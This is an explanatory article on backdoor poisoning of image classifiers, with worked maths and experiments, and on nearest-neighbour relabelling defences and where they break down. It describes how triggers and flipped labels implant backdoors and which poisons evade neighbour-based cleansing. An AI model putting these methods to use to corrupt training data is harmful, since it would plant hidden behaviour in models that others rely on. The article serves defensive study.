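# Nearest-neighbour relabelling against backdoor poisoning, and attacks adapted to it

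## Backdoor poisoning and the nearest-neighbour vote

A backdoor attack interferes with a machine-learning model's training so that the model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker does this without access to the model, by corrupting some of the examples on which somebody else will train it. In one family of defences, the defender searches the training set for examples whose labels differ from those of similar examples, then either deletes them (filtering) or corrects their labels and keeps them (relabelling).

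Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first demonstration in *BadNets*. They trained a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%, which makes these attacks hard to notice, because developers normally check a model on held-out images without such stickers. The attacker in that study was the contractor who trained the model. Much of the later work assumes a weaker attacker who can only corrupt data.

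### From truck to deer

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify trucks (the source class) as deer (the target class). The attacker picks a training photograph of a truck and stamps a 3×3 patch of black and white pixels in each corner, one of the triggers that Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) use in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. The attacker then changes the label from "truck" to "deer" and returns the picture to the training set. The picture is now a poison, a training example whose image, label or both the attacker has changed. The attacker does the same to a few more trucks. In *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022) poison 1,000 images in most of their CIFAR-10 experiments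 and note that as few as 50 can be enough.

The victim trains on the whole set. Apart from its corners, a poison looks like any other truck, and thousands of clean trucks carry the label "truck". The trigger is the only thing that sets the poisons apart, so the training run can fit their labels only by giving the trigger a great deal of weight. Wang and colleagues show how much with a linear classifier. Let the model's score for class $c$ be $w_c \cdot x$, let $x$ be a clean truck and $\delta$ the trigger, and suppose training has fitted every example with a margin of at least $\tau$. The poison must come out as a deer:

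$$(w_{\text{deer}} - w_{\text{truck}}) \cdot (x + \delta) \ge \tau$$

If the same truck without the trigger still comes out as a truck, by the same margin, then

$$(w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{deer}}) \cdot x \ge \tau$$

Adding the two lines gives

$$(w_{\text{deer}} - w_{\text{truck}}) \cdot \delta \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger has to outweigh the evidence of the truck by the margin. A deep network is not a linear classifier, and Wang and colleagues offer the argument only as a loose suggestion, but they support it with a saliency map, a picture of which pixels drive a prediction. In a poisoned network, the trigger dominates the map.

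After deployment, the attacker gives the model a new image of a truck with the four patches in its corners, and the model outputs "deer". The model still outputs "truck" for the same image without the patches.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model sends to the target class. Let $f$ be the trained model, $T$ the operation that applies the trigger, $S$ the set of source-class test images and $t$ the target class. With $\#$ for the number of members of a set,

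$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{x \in S : f(T(x)) = t\}}{\# S}$$

The attacker and the defender both want high clean accuracy, but the attacker wants a high attack success rate and the defender wants a low one. When Wang and colleagues poisoned 1,000 images with a small patch and applied no defence, the attack success rate was 98.4%. Clean accuracy was 94.19%, compared with 94.45% for a model trained on unpoisoned data, a drop too small to notice.

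Even with a perfect defence, the attack success rate stays above zero because a model without a backdoor also makes mistakes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this floor by training on clean labels and applying the trigger at test time. It was 0.1% for trucks misclassified as deer and 6.1% for dogs misclassified as cats. A 6% success rate would therefore be evidence of a surviving backdoor on the truck–deer pair but not on the dog–cat pair. Rates from different set-ups also aren't directly comparable, because studies count different images. Dey and Islam use the 1,000 test images of a single source class, whereas other attacks aim to move every class to the target.

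### Who could change what

The truck above had both its image and its label changed, which Abad, Krček and colleagues call a dirty-label attack in *SoK* (2025), their review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. The attacker must supply both the images and their labels, as a contractor who assembles a dataset or a contributor to a public one can. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training.

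In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images but leaves labels that look correct to a person. A typical poison would be a subtly altered photograph of a deer that is still labelled "deer". This suits an attacker who can submit data but can't control how others label it. NIST gives the example of a threat-intelligence platform, where anybody can upload a file and antivirus signatures then supply the label. Clean-label attacks usually need more poisons, but the attacker needs less control over the training data, and NIST regards them as the more realistic threat.

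A label-only attack changes training labels but leaves every image as the victim collected it. Jha and colleagues describe two possible attackers. The first is an annotator, or a group of colluding annotators, on a crowd-work platform of the kind that supplied labels for ImageNet's 14 million images. The second is the publisher of a teacher model, a trained model whose predictions other developers use as labels for training their own (knowledge distillation). An attacker who chooses carefully which labels to flip can teach a model to respond to a trigger that appears in no training image. Jha and colleagues changed 2% of CIFAR-10's labels and reached an attack success rate of 99.4%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

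Abad and colleagues found that, of these three kinds of attack, the vast majority of defence papers test only against dirty-label ones. A good average result in this literature therefore mostly reflects good results against poisons like the truck with four patches.

### Neighbours in a feature space

A CIFAR-10 photograph is a grid of 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Comparing two photographs number by number would mostly measure differences in background and lighting. A red truck on snow and a blue truck on asphalt are far apart by this measure. An encoder is a neural network that turns each image into another, usually shorter, list of numbers, called a vector. A well-trained encoder gives images with similar content vectors that are close together. The space of these vectors is the feature space. The smaller of the two public encoders that Dey and Islam use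 produces 384 numbers per image.

The k nearest neighbours of an image are the k other training images whose vectors lie closest to its own. The k-NN vote is the most common label among them. With k = 20, a clean image of a truck might have 18 neighbours with the label "truck", one with "car" and one with "ship", so the vote is "truck".

The same procedure can be applied to the poisoned truck. Its label is "deer", but the trigger is small and nearly all of the pixels still show a truck. If the encoder places images by their content, the poison lands among trucks, most of which are clean and correctly labelled. Its neighbours then vote "truck", which contradicts its own label. Wang and colleagues build their defence on this disagreement, which should make poisons whose content and label belong to different classes stand out from the images around them. Their method uses both filtering and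 relabelling.

The vote works only if the encoder places a poisoned image near clean images of its true class. An encoder trained on the poisoned labels may have learned the trigger too, and would then place the poison among the deer. Wang and colleagues therefore train theirs by self-supervised learning, which uses the images and ignores the labels. The vote also needs correctly labelled neighbours, so a dense enough cluster of poisons could outvote the clean images around it. It does not help against a clean-label poison that sits among deer with the label "deer", because the neighbours' labels match the poison's.

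A label-only poison is an unaltered image with the wrong label, such as an ordinary truck labelled "deer". It has no trigger to disturb the encoder, so it should be easy for the nearest-neighbour vote to correct, unless the attacker picks trucks that lie near deer in the encoder's feature space.

### Ranking the suspects

A vote gives a yes or no. Many studies use a graded version, the neighbour disagreement score, which is the fraction of an example's k neighbours that carry a different label. If $N(i)$ is the set of the $k$ neighbours of example $i$, and $y_i$ is the label with which that example reached the defender,

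$$\text{disagreement}(i) = \frac{\#\{j \in N(i) : y_j \ne y_i\}}{k}$$

A poisoned truck labelled "deer" scores 0.95 if its 20 nearest neighbours are 19 trucks and one deer, while the clean truck with 18 trucks among its 20 neighbours scores 0.1. Sorting the training set by this score ranks the most suspicious examples first, and researchers who know which examples are poisoned can check how accurate the ranking is.

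AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen poison ranks above a randomly chosen clean example. A random score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is computed by finding, for each poison, the share of examples ranked at or above it that are poisons, then averaging those shares. A random score's AUPRC is about the share of poisons in the whole set, so about 0.03 if 3% of the examples are poisons.

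When poisons are rare, AUROC can be high while AUPRC is low. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, 1,500 of them poisons, and a score ranks 1,500 clean images first, then all the poisons, then the remaining 47,000 clean images. Each poison outranks 47,000 of the 48,500 clean images, so AUROC is 0.97, but a defender who deletes the top 1,500 images removes no poisons. AUPRC is 0.31, because the share of poisons among the images ranked so far rises from almost zero at the first poison to one half at the last.

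Another score puts 1,455 poisons at the very top and the other 45 at the very bottom. Its AUROC is also 0.97, but so is its AUPRC, and deleting the top 1,500 images removes 97% of the poisons. The two scores have the same AUROC because the 1,500 misplaced clean images are only 3% of the clean data, although they are as numerous as the poisons.

Dey and Islam found a real case close to the first of these. They tested filtering against a label-only attack that flipped 3% of the labels to turn dogs into cats, and the neighbour disagreement score reached an AUROC of 0.967 but an AUPRC of 0.348. They attribute the gap to the easy examples that make up most of the ranking, which dominate AUROC, while deletion removes only the top-ranked examples.

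McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that, contrary to widespread belief, AUPRC is not always the better measure when positive examples are rare. They consider a positive example (here, a poison) that swaps places with the clean example ranked just above it. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever in the ranking the swap occurs, but AUPRC rises more the nearer the swap is to the top. The choice between them should depend on how the ranking will be used, and a defender who acts only on the most suspicious few per cent has good reason to care about the top. Both measures evaluate only the ranking, so the attack success rate of the model that the defender eventually trains has to be measured separately.

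### What the defender has to work with

The defender has the whole training set, images and labels, and controls the training that follows. In Dey and Islam's account, the defender has no list of poisons and no subset known to be clean, and does not know the source and target classes, what the trigger looks like, or whether an attack took place. The defender may run a public encoder over the images, or train one on the images without their labels, as Wang and colleagues do, but must act before the final training run. The dataset may well be clean, so the defender has to accept that the defence may damage some good examples for no benefit.

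The k-NN vote assumes less than is usual in the field. According to Abad and colleagues, the standard assumption in the literature is that the defender has a clean holdout set to use as a reference for spotting anomalies. The k-NN vote uses the bulk of the training set as its reference instead. The drawback is that this reference contains the poisoned examples.

Abad and colleagues sort backdoor defences by when they act. Post-training defences, which inspect or repair a finished model, make up nearly 60% of the papers they reviewed. In-training defences, which change the training procedure, account for 33%. Pre-training defences, which include data cleansing, account for less than 5% along with hybrids of several stages. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a group that screens inputs while the model is in use, and it classes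 Deep k-NN, an earlier defence based on nearest-neighbour comparisons, as data sanitisation before training. Cleansing has the advantage of acting before any backdoor exists, but according to NIST it works better when the poisons make up a relatively large part of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. It is hard to tell from the literature how much worse, because researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows about it, according to Abad and colleagues.

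## The relabelling rule

Once the neighbours have voted, the defender must decide how large a majority against an example's label is enough to act on, and what to do with the example. The oldest rule is to delete the example whenever the majority disagrees with its label. It comes from Wilson (1972), *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, which aimed to make nearest-neighbour classifiers more accurate on problems such as reading handwritten characters and did not consider attackers. Wilson's procedure tests every labelled example against its K nearest neighbours. A new input then gets the label of the single nearest example that remains.

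Editing of this kind makes local majorities larger. Take a region where a share $p$ of the labels is "truck" and the rest are "deer", and treat the labels as independent of one another. With K = 3, the vote is "truck" with probability

$$v = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

An example labelled "truck" survives with probability $v$, and one labelled "deer" survives with probability $1-v$. The share of "truck" among the survivors is therefore

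$$\frac{pv}{pv + (1-p)(1-v)}$$

If $p$ is 0.8, then $v$ is 0.896 and the share of "truck" labels rises to 0.97. Deletion removes about 26% of the examples in the region, and nearly a third of those are labelled "truck". If the defender instead gave every example the label its neighbours voted for, no examples would be lost, but the share of "truck" labels would rise only to 0.90. With so few neighbours, relabelling leaves more wrong labels than deletion does, although the gap narrows as K grows.

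Wilson proved that, with a very large dataset and K = 3, the error rate at any point is at most 1.149 times the lowest achievable rate. With K = 20 the figure falls only to 1.066, so Wilson doubted that using more than three neighbours was worth the trouble. The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from fixed distributions, which is not true when an attacker picks which labels to corrupt.

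Relabelling is also decades older than its use against poisoning. *Analysis of new techniques to obtain quality training sets* (Sánchez, Barandela and colleagues, 2003) traces it to a 1981 rule by Koplowitz and Brown. An example takes a label if at least k′ of its k neighbours share that label, where k′ is more than half of k, and is discarded if no label reaches k′. Sánchez and colleagues repeated this rule until the data stopped changing, then applied Wilson's deletion. Over five small datasets, the combination raised the average accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 71.0% to 76.6%, compared with 74.7% for Wilson's deletion alone. Both methods lowered accuracy on one of the five, a set of 144 wines, and Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this set was too small for the neighbours to be reliable.

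An experiment by Barandela, Gasca and Alejo (2001), in *Correccion de la muestra para el aprendizaje del perceptron multicapa*, comes closer to poisoning. They generated two overlapping classes of 100 artificial points each and mislabelled 20 points from the first class as the second, a one-way change like the one from truck to deer. The Koplowitz–Brown rule returned 70% of those points to their true class after an average of six passes. This lowered the error of a neural network trained on the data from 30.0% to 23.4%, compared with 19.4% before the mislabelling. Many of the training runs failed to converge, so these error rates are rough.

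### The 2018 algorithm

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used relabelling as a defence against an attacker. Their attacker flips training labels to make the finished classifier wrong as often as possible. There is no trigger, and the damage shows up on ordinary test data, so this is not a backdoor attack. The defence works as follows:

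1. For each training example $i$, find the set $N(i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance.
2. Find the most common label in $N(i)$ and compute the fraction of neighbours that carry it:

$$\text{conf}(i) = \max_c \frac{\#\{j \in N(i) : y_j = c\}}{k}$$

3. If $\text{conf}(i) \ge \eta$, where the threshold $\eta$ lies between 0.5 and 1, give example $i$ that label. Otherwise leave its label as it is.
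4. Optionally, repeat the whole pass until no label changes.

This rule never discards an example, unlike Koplowitz and Brown's. If the vote is inconclusive, the example keeps the label it came with. The example's own label does not affect the vote or the threshold.

Suppose k = 10 and η = 0.7. A poisoned image of a truck, labelled "deer", has eight neighbours labelled "truck". The fraction is 0.8, which is above η, so the rule correctly changes the label to "truck". A clean photograph of a cat has six neighbours labelled "dog" and four labelled "cat". The fraction is 0.6, which is below η, so the photograph keeps its label. Another clean photograph of a cat, taken from an odd angle, has eight neighbours labelled "dog", so the rule wrongly changes its label to "dog".

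Raising η to 0.9 would let the second cat keep its correct label, but the poisoned truck would also keep its false one. Both have a fraction of 0.8, so no value of η can correct the truck without also relabelling the cat. A different set of neighbours might give them different fractions, which is one reason the choice of features matters.

### The 2018 experiments

Paudice and colleagues tested their defence on three two-class problems: BreastCancer (569 examples, 30 features), handwritten 1s against 7s from the MNIST digits (13,007 examples, 784 features) and the spam dataset Spambase (4,100 examples, 54 features). They used a linear classifier and made ten random splits for each problem, with 100 examples for training, 100 for validation and the rest for testing.

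Finding the most harmful set of flips would mean searching every subset of the training data, so the attack is greedy. It tries flipping each label in turn, retrains the classifier each time, keeps the flip that most increases the loss on a validation set, and then repeats the process. Flipping 20 of 100 labels this way takes 1,810 training runs. The attacker knows the training data, the features and the learning algorithm, but is not adaptive by the definition used here, because the search does not account for the defence.

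With 20% of the labels flipped and no defence, the average test error was 2.8 times its clean level on BreastCancer, 6.0 times on MNIST and 4.5 times on Spambase. With relabelling, the error was similar to the clean level on BreastCancer and Spambase and very slightly above it on MNIST. Without an attack, the defence made the classifier slightly worse. Paudice and colleagues say this was probably because it relabelled some genuine examples.

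This is a good result against a strong attacker who does not anticipate the defence, but several features of the set-up make it hard to carry over to backdoors. The main experiments used η = 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the votes, so the threshold never prevented a relabelling and every training point took the label its neighbours voted for. In a ten-class problem like CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.5 would restrict relabelling, because votes can split several ways and leave no label with half.

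Paudice and colleagues also chose k by its performance on the validation set, which the attacker could not alter. They describe such a set as small and reasonable to require, but theirs was as large as the training set. It would be unsuitable for choosing k against a backdoor, because one cannot tell from the error on clean validation images whether a given k has removed the backdoor.

The defender can also tolerate fewer missed poisons in a backdoor attack than in an attack on accuracy. Correcting 90% of the flipped labels probably removes most of the damage from an attack on accuracy, but the same rate applied to 1,000 backdoor poisons leaves 100, and Wang and colleagues found that as few as 50 can be enough to implant a backdoor.

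The attack may have been easy for the defence to counter. Paudice and colleagues expect an aggressive attacker to flip points far from the boundary between the classes, where a wrong label does the most harm but also stands out most from its neighbours. They leave for future work attackers who try to avoid detection, and also coordinated attack points that share an objective, which they expect will require more advanced techniques. The poisons in a backdoor attack always share an objective, though they need not lie close together.

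### What k and η do

Paudice and colleagues varied k and η one at a time on BreastCancer. With η fixed at 0.5, larger values of k gave lower error when many labels were flipped, while smaller values did slightly better when few or none were. With k fixed at 10, raising η weakened the defence because the rule relabelled fewer points, while low values of η slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack. The results were more sensitive to η than to k.

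A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an attacker takes 1,000 of the 5,000 trucks in CIFAR-10's training set and labels them "deer". That is only 2% of the whole dataset but 20% of the trucks. Suppose also that every truck's neighbours are other trucks and that the poisons are scattered among them at random, so that each neighbour has a 20% chance of carrying the label "deer". The expected results of a single pass are then:

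| k | η | Poisons missed (of 1,000) | Clean trucks relabelled "deer" (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 104 | 416 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 12 | 47 |
| 11 | 0.7 | 161 | 1 |
| 51 | 0.7 | 37 | 0 |

Increasing the number of neighbours k from 3 to 11 reduces both wrong corrections and missed poisons, because a larger sample is less likely to contain a misleading majority by chance. Raising η from 0.5 to 0.7 at k = 11 almost eliminates wrong corrections but increases missed poisons from 12 to 161, enough that they could easily sustain a backdoor. Increasing k further then reverses much of that increase.

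On these assumptions the best k would be enormous. What limits it in practice is that distant neighbours are less similar. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, use the vote to correct random label noise, and they cite a bound by Gao and colleagues that contains both effects. For two classes, if each label is flipped with probability $p$ and $k$ is at least 8, the expected error of a k-NN classifier is at most

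$$R^* + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\left(2R^* + \frac{p}{1-2p}\right) + C\,\sqrt[d+1]{k/n}$$

Here $R^*$ is the lowest achievable error, $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of features. $C$ does not depend on $k$, but it is larger when there are more features or when the correct label can change more quickly from one point to the next. As $k$ grows, the middle term shrinks and the last term grows, because the neighbourhood widens and takes in examples that may belong to another class.

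The middle term also shows that more label noise requires more neighbours. The fraction $p/(1-2p)$ is 0.33 when 20% of the labels are wrong and 2 when 40% are, six times as much. Because the bound divides this fraction by $\sqrt{k}$, keeping the term the same size would take 36 times as many neighbours. The true error may be far below the bound, so the bound isn't a reliable guide to choosing k, but it agrees with what Paudice and colleagues saw on BreastCancer.

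For a backdoor, the relevant noise level is the fraction of wrong labels in the poisons' neighbourhood. In the truck example above, that fraction is 20%, so a defender who assumed 2% everywhere would choose too small a k. If clustered poisons push the fraction above one half, sampling more neighbours from the same cluster makes the wrong label more likely to win the vote.

### How clean examples lose their labels

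The rule assumes that similar examples are likely to share a label. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes this assumption as the weakness of neighbour-based correction in general. The assumption fails where classes overlap, even for unpoisoned data.

Paudice and colleagues were not very worried about this because they expected the rule to relabel a similar fraction of genuine points in each class, so that the mistakes would roughly balance and the boundary between the classes would stay where it was. That is plausible when the two classes are about equally common where they overlap. But if a region contains three dogs for every cat, thoroughly mixed, then with k = 11 and a simple majority, the rule would relabel about 97% of the cats there as "dog" and only 3% of the dogs as "cat".

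The same can happen to rare kinds of example within a class of normal size. For example, a dataset's only eight photographs of hairless cats might lie close together in the feature space, surrounded by dogs. Each photograph's nearest neighbours are then the other seven. With k = 10 and η = 0.7, seven of the ten votes are for "cat", so all eight keep their labels. With k = 30, 23 votes come from outside the group. If they are all for "dog", the fraction is 0.77, which exceeds η, and the rule relabels all eight as dogs. This is worse than deleting them, because it teaches the model that hairless cats are dogs instead of just leaving it without examples of them.

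Barandela and colleagues applied their full cleaning procedure, relabelling followed by deletion, to seven standard real datasets whose labels they had not altered. Error fell on five, did not change on the sixth, and rose from 25.1% to 44.4% on the seventh, a four-class set called Vehicle. Deletion alone also raised error on Vehicle, to 36.1%, so a point's neighbours were evidently poor predictors of its class there. Averaged over all seven datasets, error was 26.0% after the full procedure and 25.7% after deletion alone, which gives no reason to prefer relabelling on data that may be clean.

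One remedy for classes that are rare overall is to copy their examples until they are better represented. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) tested this with filtering when the attacker's target class was the smallest in the dataset. Copying made the defence very effective at removing poisons and kept its performance nearly constant across different degrees of imbalance. A defender who relabels would have to be careful with the copies, because any poison that carries the rare label is copied too, and its copies, at distance zero, would all vote for the false label.

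### Repeated passes

Paudice and colleagues allow the rule to run again on its own output. The earlier cat with six neighbours labelled "dog" and four labelled "cat" kept its label at η = 0.7. If one of those four is the oddly angled cat that the first pass relabelled "dog", the count in the second pass is seven to three. The fraction reaches 0.7, so the rule relabels a second clean cat as "dog", which may in turn cause it to relabel a third.

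The same mechanism can also correct poisons that the first pass missed. Suppose a poisoned truck has six neighbours labelled "truck" and keeps its wrong label after the first pass. If that pass corrected another poison among its neighbours labelled "deer", the second pass will correct this one too. Repetition strengthens whichever label was already ahead locally, so whether it helps depends on how good the first pass was.

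Tomek (1976), in *An Experiment with the Edited Nearest-Neighbor Rule*, encountered a theoretical version of the problem with repeated deletion. In simulations, repeating Wilson's editing until nothing changed gave lower error on average than a single pass. But Wilson's proof covers only the first pass. After that, the examples are no longer independent, because whether each one survived depended on the labels around it. Tomek could not prove that the improvement would hold in general.

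Repeated relabelling may never stop changing labels, whereas repeated deletion must eventually stop because the dataset can only shrink. With k = 1, two examples that are each other's nearest neighbour and carry different labels will swap labels on every pass if all labels are updated together. A defender therefore needs to limit the number of passes. Stromberg and colleagues use one. They expect it to correct most randomly flipped labels, and further passes to reduce the noise everywhere except in small clusters where it happens to be especially high.

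*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) addresses the same risk in a method that uses a neural network instead of the vote. It warns that using only the latest correction as the next training label could amplify errors in that correction. It therefore combines the corrections from successive rounds, counting the original label as the first, so that one bad round doesn't overwrite everything before it. Including the original label is a drawback against a backdoor, because the attacker chose that label for the poisoned examples.

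### Later versions of the rule

One way to improve the vote is to take neighbours only from a trusted set. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues, 2022) does this in extending the 2018 defence to six kinds of movement recorded by smartphone sensors. The trusted set is collected under supervision, which keeps poisoned examples out of the vote. Each incoming example gets the most common label among its trusted neighbours, with no threshold. In the experiments, the trusted set made up between 5% and 25% of the training data, far more than the defender has in most backdoor studies. The attacker, like the one in 2018, wants to reduce accuracy. Flipping 5% of the labels at random reduced one neural network's accuracy from 94% to 77%.

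A defender with no trusted data can try to identify a cleaner part of the training set. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) does so for text classifiers whose training labels came from language models. It first tracks how each example moves through the feature space during training, and sets aside those that stay far from their assigned label or move erratically. The remaining examples then vote on the labels of those set aside. If one label's probability exceeds a threshold, the example gets that label. Otherwise, the method keeps the two most likely labels as candidates, whereas the 2018 rule would leave the old label in place. For the cat with six votes for "dog" and four for "cat", it would keep both labels. But the first step relies on training with the corrupted labels, and a network that has learned a trigger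 may place a poisoned example close to its false label.

The 2018 rule also throws information away: once a vote passes the threshold, the label that the example arrived with counts for nothing. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) takes that label into account. For an example with features $x$ and observed label $\tilde{y}$, it looks for the true label $y$ that makes the following product largest:

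$$P(y \mid x) \cdot P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$$

The first factor is the probability of the label given the features. The second is the probability that an example of class $y$ would receive the observed label.

Suppose that, judging by its features, the oddly angled cat is a dog with probability 0.8 and a cat with probability 0.2. If 95% of such cats and 5% of such dogs are labelled "cat", multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.19 for "cat" and 0.04 for "dog". The image therefore keeps its "cat" label, although eight of ten neighbours are labelled "dog".

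With similar figures, the poisoned truck also keeps its false label. Its features give "truck" a probability of 0.8 and "deer" a probability of 0.2, but honest annotators almost never call a truck a deer. If they do so 1% of the time, the product is 0.008 for "truck" and 0.19 for "deer". Taking normal annotation mistakes into account therefore protects unusual clean examples, but also an attacker whose label changes don't resemble those mistakes. The 2026 method learns its error rates partly from the examples it flags as suspicious, so a large enough batch of trucks labelled "deer" might raise the estimated rate and reverse the result, though a small batch might not.

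## The feature space in which neighbours are found

Every version of the rule depends on which images count as neighbours, and that depends on the feature space. The vote can expose a poisoned truck image only if the space meets two conditions. First, images of the same class must lie close together, so that a truck's neighbours are mostly trucks. Second, neither the trigger nor the false label may move the poisoned image away from the other trucks. Pixel space fails the first condition, and features from a model trained on the poisoned labels fail the second.

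Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, state the first condition exactly. They use the k-NN vote to detect ordinary labelling mistakes, not backdoors. A dataset satisfies their condition, for a given $k$ and $\varepsilon$, if an example and all of its $k$ nearest neighbours belong to the same true class with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This is stricter than the vote needs. If each of 20 neighbours independently has a 95% chance of being a truck, all 20 are trucks only 36% of the time, but trucks almost always have the majority. Their analysis, like Wilson's proof, assumes independent labels, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses which labels to change.

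### Pixels

Raw measurements are sometimes good enough for finding neighbours. The 2018 relabelling rule used the pixel values of handwritten 1s and 7s, which are all white strokes centred on a black background. According to Zhu and colleagues, tabular data can also be compared directly, whereas images and text usually need to pass through a pre-trained network first.

A small trigger hardly changes an image's position in pixel space. Four 3×3 patches cover 36 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, so a poisoned image of a truck stays close to its clean original. But the original's neighbours are images with a similar background and brightness, and many of them aren't trucks.

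In *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) show that comparing pixels reveals little about what images contain. They added copies of some photographs to STL-10, a standard ten-class image set, after rotating, flipping, resizing, padding and blurring the copies. They then measured how well different similarity measures ranked each photograph and its copy above unrelated pairs. Structural similarity, which compares local patterns of pixels, reached an AUROC of 0.625. An encoder trained on the same images without labels reached 1.000 to three decimal places. A measure that often fails to match a photograph with its own altered copy is unlikely to match photographs of two different trucks.

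### Features fitted to the poisoned labels

A network trained to classify images brings trucks together because it has to give them all the same label. But if some trucks are labelled "deer", the same training puts them with the deer. The linear classifier of Wang and colleagues shows why. The trigger $\delta$ alone had to add at least $2\tau$ more to the score for "deer" than to the score for "truck", and a faint trigger can do this only if the weights are large. If $\delta$ becomes ten times fainter, the minimum length of $w_{\text{deer}} - w_{\text{truck}}$ in the direction of the trigger becomes ten times greater.

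The argument assumes that training continues until the model has fitted the poisons. It also assumes that the model still classifies the clean original as a truck with margin $\tau$, even though the poison replaced that image in the training set. High clean accuracy makes this plausible for most trucks but doesn't guarantee it for any particular one. Finally, the argument needs a linear model and a trigger that adds the same $\delta$ to each image. If the trigger is a patch that replaces pixels, $\delta$ depends on the pixels it erases, and a trigger that warps the image has no fixed $\delta$ either.

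Most of these restrictions disappear when the argument starts from features. The last layer of a typical deep classifier is itself linear, but its input is the feature vector $h(x)$ rather than the image. If $x'$ is the poisoned version of $x$, and both margins hold, the same reasoning gives

$$(w_{\text{deer}} - w_{\text{truck}}) \cdot \big(h(x') - h(x)\big) \ge 2\tau$$

This holds for any kind of trigger and any number of layers before the last one. The poison must therefore lie at least $2\tau / \lVert w_{\text{deer}} - w_{\text{truck}} \rVert$ away from its clean original, in the direction that separates deer from trucks. A change of 36 pixels moves the poison across the class boundary, where its neighbours are likely to be deer or other poisons. Both carry the label "deer", so their vote agrees with the false label.

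A label-only poison also ends up in the target class's region of feature space, but more directly. If an ordinary image of a truck is labelled "deer", the network has to output "deer" for it, so its features must lie on the deer side. Dey and Islam cite an earlier analysis by Jha and colleagues, in which the mislabelled images drift into the target class as training proceeds.

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with a dirty-label attack and the other with a clean-label attack. Both attacks used the same 2×2 square as the trigger. The researchers then plotted the features in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. In both plots, the poisons formed a separate cluster. A poison's neighbours in such a cluster are other poisons, which all carry the target label.

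The vote may also mislabel unusual clean images in such a space. Zhu and colleagues warn that rare clean examples can be harder for a network to memorise than common mislabelled ones, so the eight hairless cats from the earlier example might look more suspicious than a thousand poisoned trucks.

### Features learned without labels

If the labels pull the poisons towards the deer, an obvious remedy is to train the encoder without them. Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use SimCLR, a self-supervised method that teaches an encoder to recognise two altered copies of the same image. It takes a batch of $M$ images and makes two copies of each by random cropping, flipping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns the $2M$ copies into vectors. If $z_i$ is the vector of copy $i$ and $z_j$ is the vector of the other copy of the same image, the loss for copy $i$ is

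$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\theta\big)}{\sum_{m \ne i} \exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_m)/\theta\big)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The sum runs over all other copies in the batch, including $j$. The temperature $\theta$ controls how strongly the loss depends on differences in similarity. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the average loss over all copies.

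In a batch of two images, each copy has one partner and is also compared with the two copies of the other image. Let $\theta$ be 0.5, and suppose the similarity is 0.9 to the partner and 0.1 to each of the other two copies. The loss is then 0.34. If all three similarities were equal, it would be 1.10. The encoder can reduce the loss only by finding features that both copies of an image share and the other images lack.

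The formula contains no labels, so training doesn't reward the encoder for placing a truck with the deer. The random alterations also make a small trigger unreliable as a feature. Cropping may remove a corner patch from one copy and leave it in the other, and an encoder that reacted strongly to the patch would then place the two copies further apart. The truck's outline usually survives, so it is more reliable for matching the copies. Huang and colleagues argue that such alterations damage the trigger so much that the encoder can't learn it.

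This is a reason to expect poisons among trucks, but not a proof. The loss pushes two different trucks apart, as it does any two different images, though experiments show that classes still form groups. A trigger that covers the whole image can also survive cropping, and since few other images in the batch have it, the encoder could use it to tell a poisoned image from most others. Wang and colleagues present the argument as a hypothesis about triggers of small magnitude.

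Training the encoder without labels is not enough either. Wang and colleagues also tried an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct each image from its vector. The vote in its feature space agreed with the labels of only 22% of the clean images, against 89% with SimCLR. Reconstruction rewards the encoder for recording colours and backgrounds, much the same information that made pixels a poor guide.

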